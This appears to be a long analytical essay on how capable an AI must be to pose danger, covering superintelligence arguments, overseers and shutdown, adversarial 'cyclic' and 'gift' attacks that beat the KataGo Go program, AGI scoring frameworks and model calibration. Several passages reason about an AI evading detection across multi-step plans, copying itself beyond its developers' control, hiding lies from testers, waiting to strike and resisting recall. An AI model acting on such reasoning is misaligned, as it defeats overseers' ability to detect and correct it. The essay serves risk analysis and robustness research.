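*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a high threshold. They define superintelligence about as broadly as Bostrom does, as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and of steering events towards a chosen outcome, wherever humans leave much room for improvement. They argue that building such a mind with anything like current methods would be enough to kill everyone. This leaves open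 whether a weaker AI could do the same. In their fictional scenario, the AI escapes and does immense damage well before it becomes superintelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how much ability would be enough. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money than the last, the top one kills everybody, and no one can see where the top is. This fits with Carlsmith's position better than the titles suggest. Carlsmith describes roughly the least ability that would make power-seeking worth taking seriously, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe a level they think would certainly be fatal. The dispute is about the wide range between those levels, and where danger begins within it may not depend on ability alone.

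### Which opponents matter

A system can be more capable than its creators without being dangerous. Deep Blue played chess far better than the engineers who built it, but they could still switch it off. Schoolteachers often teach pupils who become more intelligent than they are, without losing control of society.

An AI's creators matter here only insofar as they would also be the ones to stop it. Three groups with very different strengths might do that. The development team knows how the system works, or at least how it was made. Overseers, who may be employees, outside auditors or monitoring software, have logs, permissions and an off switch. The rest of the world has police forces, armies, banks, rival companies and other AI systems.

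Overseers don't have to be as capable as the system they watch. A night guard can stop a burglar who is much better with locks, because the guard only has to notice him and call the police. In Carlsmith's example of an easy case, a laboratory sees an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. An AI with the same abilities would be much harder to stop if it had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

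The length of the plan also matters. Suppose every step carries a 10% chance of detection, and overseers shut the system down at the first detection. The system will complete a five-step plan about 59% of the time, but a fifty-step plan only about once in 200 attempts. This assumes the risks are independent, which they may not be. If an early step disables the alarm, the later steps may carry almost no risk. Retries also favour the attacker when a failed attempt has no consequences. A method that works only 5% of the time will succeed at least once in twenty attempts about 64% of the time, and a system with many copies can easily make twenty attempts.

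The table applies the comparison to several harms. The entries are rough, since a careless defender lowers any of them.

| Harm | Whom the system must outmatch | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passing off bad work as good | Whoever checks the work | Very little |
| Breaking into one organisation's network | That organisation's defenders, and its own overseers if they are watching | A connection to the network |
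| Surviving outside its developers' control | Its overseers, then the companies and authorities that look for it | Computing power, and money or stolen access to pay for it |
| Helping a person to carry out a mass attack | The safeguards on the model, while the person must evade the authorities | A willing person, materials and practical skill |
| Taking control of a country | The government, its armed forces, its allies and any AI systems they use | Control of physical force, or the obedience of people who have it |
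| Disempowering humanity | Governments, institutions and other AI systems, unless they fail to cooperate | All of the above, for long enough to make the result permanent |

The central claim, that a system need only exceed its builders and overseers in the relevant abilities, is most plausible for the first two harms, although an AI attempting the second, a break-in, must also outmatch the target's own defenders. The 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face was a harm of this kind. For the last two harms the claim is false as it stands, because an AI that defeated a company's safety team would still have to deal with everyone else who found out.

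Carlsmith makes the same point about ability. An AI could outperform the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, without outperforming the best human organisations using the best available technology, which would include AI that does what people want. A skilled hacking system has to beat the defences of its own time, and those may be much better than today's. He cites Drexler's distinction, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". A supercapability is something a system can do extremely well, but it gives no superpower if others can match or block it.

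Karnofsky doubts that such a balance of power would help. He argues that if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. His argument depends heavily on that condition. If ten companies each run 30 million equally capable copies and the AIs of one company rebel, the other nine companies have 270 million copies to fight them. If all ten used the same flawed training method and all the copies rebel, the defenders have none, even though the AIs are no more capable than in the first case. The likelihood of the second case depends on whether AI systems tend to go wrong in the same way and whether they could coordinate without anyone noticing.

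Carlsmith shares part of Karnofsky's worry, since he thinks humanity could lose to many AIs that also compete with each other. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans even though no single human rules the world. But Carlsmith expects rival AIs, defensive AI and human institutions to complicate the contest, and he warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "arbitrarily capable". Even a very capable system may need computing power, experimental results or manufacturing capacity that it cannot get quickly or secretly.

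### Motive and access

The argument doesn't explain why an AI would attack. Karnofsky sets that question aside by asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that try to overthrow them. He thinks anyone who accepts that such an attack could succeed should already be worried, because very few things could end civilisation if they "tried". That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

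Other versions of the argument address the AI's motive separately from its power. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which reconstructs the book's central argument, has one premise about the AI's power and another stating that abilities are independent of goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats advanced capability, power-seeking and permanent disempowerment as distinct claims. Such claims are usually linked by *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with nearly any ambitious aim has a reason to acquire some.

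Carlsmith adds that this reasoning applies only to a system that meets two conditions. It must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world must be good enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, meets the first condition but not the second. Its model covers only the Go board, so it would not seek a bigger computer however good it became at Go.

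Most of Carlsmith's doubt is about the steps that come after capability. He gave a 65% chance that systems meeting all his conditions would be feasible and affordable by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that the whole chain would end in catastrophe by then. This implies about an 8% chance that the remaining steps would all happen if such systems became feasible. In 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, which implies more than 15% for the remaining steps if the 65% stayed the same. These are one person's guesses, and he calls them highly unstable. Someone could accept his whole account of dangerous abilities and still disagree with him about nearly everything else.

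A person who misuses an AI can provide much of what the system lacks. The AI then doesn't need its own objectives or any understanding of power, because the person has both and can also give it money, passwords and equipment. Some harms therefore require much less ability from the AI. The opponents also depend on who misuses the AI. An outside criminal has to get past the developer's safeguards, but a government or company that misuses its own AI controls the safeguards, so only outsiders can stop it.

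Access is easier to explain than motive, because people have good reason to grant it. Carlsmith imagines a laboratory full of chimpanzees genetically engineered to be far more intelligent than humans, which will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who rewards them properly. Some people would want to keep them locked up, but the chimpanzees would gain influence without having to break out. In a pandemic the pressure to use them would be intense, and politicians who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it.

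Good behaviour during testing might also mislead the people who grant access. Carlsmith points out that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Less capable systems will probably make clumsy attempts that give early warning, and an overconfident one might strike before it had much chance of winning. A better strategist would know when to wait, so developers could see fewer bad incidents and wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem.

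### Does intelligence bring power?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that greater ability can become greater power. Torres writes that "intelligence yields power" because a smarter organism can change its environment more effectively to reach its goals. Humans flatten anthills in pursuit of their own goals, without hating ants. But if intelligence means effectiveness at changing the world, Torres's claim is true by definition and doesn't show whether a machine that excels at mathematics would have that effectiveness. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Bostrom of similarly shifting between three conceptions of intelligence, one of which is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans do.

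*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputed the evolutionary evidence. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increases that came before humans had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to us as a man is to a mouse, he wrote, but "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Carlsmith, who is far more worried about AI than Davis, similarly concedes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent.

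*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, develops this into the most important objection to the whole argument. It argues that intelligence is badly defined and, more importantly, that power is at stake rather than intelligence. Power here means the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but far more power, thanks to accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. In that sense we are already "superintelligent" compared with our ancestors, and further technology, including AI, can keep increasing human power.

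Narayanan and Kapoor then separate two steps that discussions of superintelligence tend to merge. The first is that rising capability might give AI systems more power, and the second is that powerful systems might escape human control. People who fear superintelligence usually take the first step for granted and try to prevent the second by giving the AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep rising, but they would intervene at the first step. They propose audits, monitoring, fail-safes, strict limits on what each system may access, and stronger defences for likely targets, all of which are familiar from other dangerous technologies. Because a system that nobody can control is usually a bad product, they expect companies to adopt many of these measures out of self-interest.

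They also doubt that AI will far surpass people in some of the skills that takeover stories rely on. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction doesn't cover all persuasion, so an AI could be much better than any human at winning debates or raising money for charity and still fail to talk a guard into unlocking a door.

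The objection seriously weakens the inference that an AI is dangerous if it exceeds its creators. It does much less to weaken the claim that an AI is dangerous if it can outmatch those who would stop it, because that claim already accounts for the defenders' power. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect advise people to keep AI from gaining that advantage, and they too think superintelligence is the wrong threshold. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the defenders can stay ahead.

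In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes the claims that human performance is close to a ceiling in areas such as forecasting and persuasion, and that controls would be enough for very capable systems with the wrong goals. In a later joint article, members of the two camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until what they call "strong AGI" exists, but that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. Much of the remaining dispute is about how soon such systems will arrive and how quickly people will put them to use.

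Tools made humans more powerful because only humans could use them, but Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could also use existing technology, invent more of it and form organisations of their own. An AI that can learn from what people have written doesn't have to repeat thousands of years of cultural progress. It would still lack land, factories and legal authority, but people with access to those things could let it use them, either freely or for payment.

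The risk therefore depends a good deal on how much access people give AI systems under competitive pressure. Carlsmith expects some people to take risks for profit or military advantage, and thinks the number who could do so will grow as more companies and countries learn to build such systems. But he also points to pharmaceuticals, where companies compete fiercely to be first and safety hasn't collapsed, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards high enough. Unlike a dangerous drug, however, an AI system might try to prevent its own recall.

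## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

A program can be far better at a board game than the people who made it and still lose badly to much weaker players. This happens even though board games seem like the easiest place to compare an AI with its opponents, because every contest has a winner. The best-documented example is KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019.

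In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search looks ahead, starting with the moves the network rates highly. At each new position it reaches, it uses the network's estimate to update the ratings of the moves that led there. Each line of moves it explores this way counts as one "visit". More visits make KataGo stronger but slower.

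The network learned from games that KataGo played against itself. Training pushed its move probabilities towards the moves the search had preferred, and its estimates of who would win towards the actual results. A better network made the search better, which produced better games to learn from. The whole process took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

There is strong evidence that KataGo is superhuman. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after about 500 processor-days of training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a later version of KataGo was much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1,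 but only with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. He said he chose the handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

Shin thought three stones would have given him the advantage. Some analysts had suggested that as many as six might be necessary, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The gap in ordinary play may therefore be smaller than those analysts believed, although three games are little evidence and Shin wasn't confident that he could keep winning with two stones.

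### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call an adversary, to beat KataGo in particular rather than to be a stronger Go player in general. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that were bad in general but worked against this opponent. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights.

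The adversary would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary to succeed won by tricking KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

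One might fairly dismiss those wins as a quirk of the scoring rules, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games once the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It didn't need the passing trick, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table gives its results against KataGo without the added rule, with the adversary using only 600 visits per move.

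| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

The second adversary wins with a "cyclic attack". It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the adversary captures it, which usually decides the game.

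For most of a game it loses to the adversary, KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In some games it swings widely before settling on a loss, while the adversary's own estimate changes slowly and is less confident. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes KataGo as still confident many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

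KataGo's estimates come from games against itself, which may help explain this. A copy with the same blind spot might never make the capture, so 99% could be roughly right as a forecast of a game against that copy. But it is a terrible judgement of the position, and almost entirely wrong as a forecast of a game against the adversary.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help during play, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The world's best player, by contrast, needed two extra stones against KataGo in 2026. The KataGo versions were years apart, so the comparison isn't exact, but such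 a large difference comes much more from knowing the trick than from skill at Go.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, with a slightly different cyclic attack.

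*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then systematically tested three defences. The first was the developers' own method, which by then had been running for much longer and with more positions. The second was nine rounds of training, in each of which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the result. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

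| Defence | Against older adversaries | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made cyclic positions | Never lost to the original | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost only a few percent of games | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits to one adversary, and 81% at 512 visits to another |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

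All the new adversaries in the table used cyclic attacks. KataGo's usual network is convolutional, which means it analyses the board starting from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that it might therefore learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on a large ring. The third defence tested this idea by using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

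Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 when KataGo searched 512 visits per move, but it did less well when KataGo searched more. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training that network.

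Wu discussed both weaknesses in comments on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about this work. Rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them, and they come in an enormous number of varieties. A ring can be large or small, and the group inside it may be safe, doomed or undecided. An adversary needs only one variety that KataGo misjudges. In an earlier discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he pointed out that editing the position to break the ring, while keeping its other important features, often removes KataGo's error. The gift attack, by contrast, depends on a rule that almost never matters, and the network's estimates in these positions don't change when the rule does.

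### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average-case performance is how well it does against the opponents and positions it usually meets, and its worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent best at beating it. KataGo's average-case performance is superhuman, but its worst-case performance is not, because people can beat it.

Game theorists measure a player's worst-case weakness as *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than against a perfect one. If the two sides take each colour equally often, nobody can win more than half their games against a perfect player. An adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points.

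The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single ranking of Go strength can describe all three results. This complicates the claim that an AI is dangerous if it exceeds its builders and overseers in the relevant abilities. Before a Go match, anyone would have named skill at Go as the relevant ability, and by that measure Pelrine should have had no chance.

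But the adversary beats the strongest program its makers could get, even though it probably plays worse Go than they do. If a company relied on an AI to guard something, a generally weaker attacker might get past it with one good trick. Requiring an AI to outperform its opponents across a whole domain before calling it dangerous can therefore be too strict, even when the domain is as narrow as Go.

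People hoping to stop a dangerous AI can't count on finding such a trick in time. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and studying with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The researchers found them with a frozen copy of the program, a lot of computing power and as many failed attempts as they liked. An AI company can test its own model that way before release, but people attacked by somebody else's model usually can't. A weakness in one system may still carry over to another. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used cyclic attacks against both.

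### Will more training close the gaps?

There is evidence that scale and training help. More search lowered the adversary's win rate. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round arms race 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training against a known attack takes little computation and works well. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of this training could make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding attacks faster, so that a program can practise against many more of them, or getting programs to learn more from each one.

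*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method of the first kind, called MADRID. It searches directly for varied situations in which a program fails, without training an adversary, which should make it much faster. KataGo now also has transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but AI Sensei sells Go analysis based on KataGo. Doing better in ordinary fights also doesn't show that a program can withstand an adversary trained to find its mistakes.

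Every defence Tseng and colleagues tried eventually failed. The original KataGo still lost 72% of its games with about 2,400 times as much search, an increase from 4,096 to ten million visits. The repaired programs learned surprisingly little from the attacks they practised against. To a human, the differences between the cyclic attacks are minor, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

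Both research teams had hoped that training against a varied population of opponents would work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea in another two-player game by freezing each trained program and training a new opponent to exploit it. Two methods that use several opponents, called League and PSRO, made programs harder to exploit than training without an opponent did. But the exploiter still ended up winning more than half its games against programs from every method.

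*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a related fragility in programs for small games, including simplified poker, and longer training didn't fix it. But the attacker could remove some of the program's legal moves, a much greater power than a Go opponent has, so the result is only weak evidence about KataGo.

So far, training has made these weaknesses harder to exploit but has not eliminated them. It could eliminate them if finding attacks becomes easy enough. Stronger average play alone is unlikely to do so, because KataGo was already far beyond human level on average when Wang and colleagues beat it.

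It is less clear how vulnerable a general AI system would be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A general system might also avoid the cyclic attack after reading a description of it, as a novice can, whereas KataGo can learn only from positions and results. Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended tasks to be harder to secure than Go, where an opponent has a limited set of legal moves and the program is already far better than people. Attackers have many more ways to exploit a system that reads text and uses software tools, but its developers also have more ways to teach it about its mistakes.

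## Frontier models with uneven ability and misjudged confidence

A Go program has one skill to test, but a language model can attempt almost anything people do with text and software. Comparing it with people therefore means choosing which tasks to include, which people to test and how to combine the results. Depending on those choices, the same model can look close to human level or far below it.

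### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by performance and breadth. The table gives its levels and some of its 2023 examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
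| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level only if it performs at least that well on most cognitive tasks. A model that programs better than any living person but does most other things like a beginner is therefore only an "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues gave that rating to the chatbots of 2023, which they thought were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

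They don't say how many tasks count as "most", although they expect the right figure to be very high and probably below 100%. A model that matched skilled adults on 85% of tasks would be a Competent AGI if the requirement were 80%, but an Emerging AGI if it were 90%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the division into two columns makes every system either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead.

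Morris and colleagues call a general system at Level 5 an artificial superintelligence. This requires less than Bostrom's definition, because a system could qualify by being only slightly better than the best human at each task. The percentiles describe ordinary performance, not the worst case. KataGo would presumably be at Level 5, like AlphaZero, even though amateurs have beaten it with a trick.

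"Levels of AGI" predicts that most concerns about existential risk will arise at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. Its example is an AI that can outperform its human operators on a broad range of tasks and might deceive them. Few operators are in the 99th percentile at everything, so a system might outperform them well before it became a Virtuoso AGI. The example therefore fits a threshold relative to the operators better than the paper's absolute one.

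### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI.

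| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

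Both models scored zero for storage, which means that neither could learn something new in one session and still know it in the next. Both also got none of the four retrieval points for not making things up. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, although several newer generations had come out.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weighting is a choice. If some harm depended only on the first five abilities in the table, GPT-5 would have 40 of the 50 relevant points, or 80%. On the other five it has 17, or 34%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the theory leaves the tester to decide how to weight the abilities, treat memory and combine the scores, so the theory's good reputation doesn't automatically extend to the total.

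*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the totals using averages that give low scores more influence than an ordinary average does, so strengths make up less for weaknesses. Averaging the square roots of the ten scores and squaring the result lowers GPT-5 from 57% to about 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 15%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, is 0% for both models because each has at least one score of zero.

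How to average a system's scores depends on what the system has to do. If a job needs all ten abilities, the weakest one may determine how well the system does it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an artificial mind to an engine held back by its worst component. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability. But if a harm requires only three abilities, a system that has those three could cause it despite scoring zero on a fourth.

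The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model that solves problems no mathematician has solved would also get 10. A ceiling makes sense for a definition of human-level AI, but it means the total cannot show how far a system exceeds humans in any one skill, which is what someone worried about a narrow superhuman system most needs to know.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat their scale as a danger threshold. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens, "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run complex attacks on power grids or banks, and "Self-Sustaining AI", which could obtain resources and defend its own existence. If any of these arrived before AGI, the danger could begin while the total score was well below 100.

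In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another set of ten cognitive abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. These adults are much easier to beat at specialised work than the skilled adults in the Levels of AGI. A model might draft a contract better than 95% of them and still do it worse than most lawyers. The ten abilities include metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. The researchers say that good tests of metacognition are scarce, and their illustrative profiles are of hypothetical systems.

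### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of the harness

OpenAI began to release its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, and its results show how hard it is to describe one model's profile. Astra did extremely well on mathematics. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath problem collection, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set between the two results and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.

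ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that, like real tasks, the games require a player to deal with novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. Humans can solve all of the games, but the best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September the foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

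The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that gives it the task, carries out its actions and controls what it can see of its earlier work. ARC Prize got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. It got 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model sees. Astra is very uneven by the first score, since it can do almost all of the hardest maths problems but often does badly at games that people can solve. This particular unevenness almost disappears with the second score.

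The Standard score is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. Burnell and colleagues would still test whole systems, including their tools, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

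Danger should surely be judged by the whole system, meaning the model and its harness (the software and tools around it), because the harm is the same whichever part supplies the ability. The harness can also change after a company has finished its safety tests. If a model is harmless only because it loses track of long plans, a user may remove that protection by giving it a better way to keep notes, without any new training.

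Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One example is a model that makes up for being unable to store memories by reading an entire software project at once. They argue that this is inefficient, breaks down on work that takes days or weeks, and creates an illusion of generality. They may be right about generality, but a model doesn't need long-term memory to carry out an attack that takes an afternoon.

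### The objection that there is no ladder

Some critics think it is a mistake to rank machines above or below people. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They say human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs and from learning continuously by acting in the world. A language model has no body or needs, but it has learned from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at some things that any child can do. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent, and that people ask mainly because the machines talk like us.

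Kevin Kelly raised an earlier version of this objection against Bostrom on his blog, The Technium. He complained that Bostrom draws intelligence as a line from small animals to geniuses, almost like loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine the line rising forever. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the underlying disagreement. Realists think intelligence is one capacity that we could measure in any system, while pluralists think it is many context-dependent capacities that no single measure can capture.

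The pluralists have a strong case against single scores. GPT-5 scores 57%, 49% or 0% depending on which average is used, and the test results don't show which average is correct. The realists can reply that abilities often go together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that many abilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used to train them. That supports roughly ranking models against each other, but not against people, whose mix of abilities is very different.

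However, the objection does less damage to the idea of superintelligence than it may seem to. If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher under any positive weighting of the tasks, so nobody has to agree on the weights. Bostrom's definition is close to this, since it compares ability in each domain and requires a lead in virtually all of them. The objection does rule out the assumption that a machine must surpass humans in general ability before it can be dangerous in a particular domain. A relative threshold doesn't need a single scale of general ability, because it compares a specific skill with that of specific opponents.

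### Do models know when they are wrong?

Calibration is one of the abilities in which models have lagged, though it is harder to measure than it sounds. One common source of calibration figures is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-level academic questions. The testers asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, then calculated a calibration error. The usual method is to group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and take the root mean square of the gaps. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so if half of a model's answers fall in groups with a 40-point gap and the other half in groups with no gap, the error is about 28 points rather than the simple average of 20.

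All the models tested were badly calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, notes in an appendix that most had calibration errors above 70%. It also warns against using this number to measure hallucination, the habit of making up false statements, because a model that gave only false answers, with 0% confidence in each, would be perfectly calibrated.

Errors in the test also inflate the figures. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answers such a question correctly and with confidence is scored as confidently wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the answers it could and tested the models again. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56 points to 49. So the bad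 answers explain only a small part of the problem. A model with 48% accuracy that claimed to be completely certain every time would have an error of 52 points, just 3 more than Gemini 3 Pro's.

Results from Humanity's Last Exam also call for caution because the exam consists mostly of questions that leading models had failed during screening. Anyone given questions selected this way will do worse than usual, and will look overconfident if they expected their usual score.

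*GRACE* (2025) used an easier kind of test, quiz questions that reveal one clue at a time. In early 2025, the top human teams were still more accurate and better calibrated than the models.

Misjudged confidence may come partly from how developers train and test models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) observes that the extra training that reduces false statements also worsens calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains a fifth of a point on average by guessing. They suggest telling the model in advance about a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses four points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right. This would encourage honesty in a model that estimates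 its chances accurately, but would do little for one that puts them at 80% when they are really 20%.

### Can models predict their own success?

Researchers can learn little from trivia and exam questions about how a model judges its chances of success on a long task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its success, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task.

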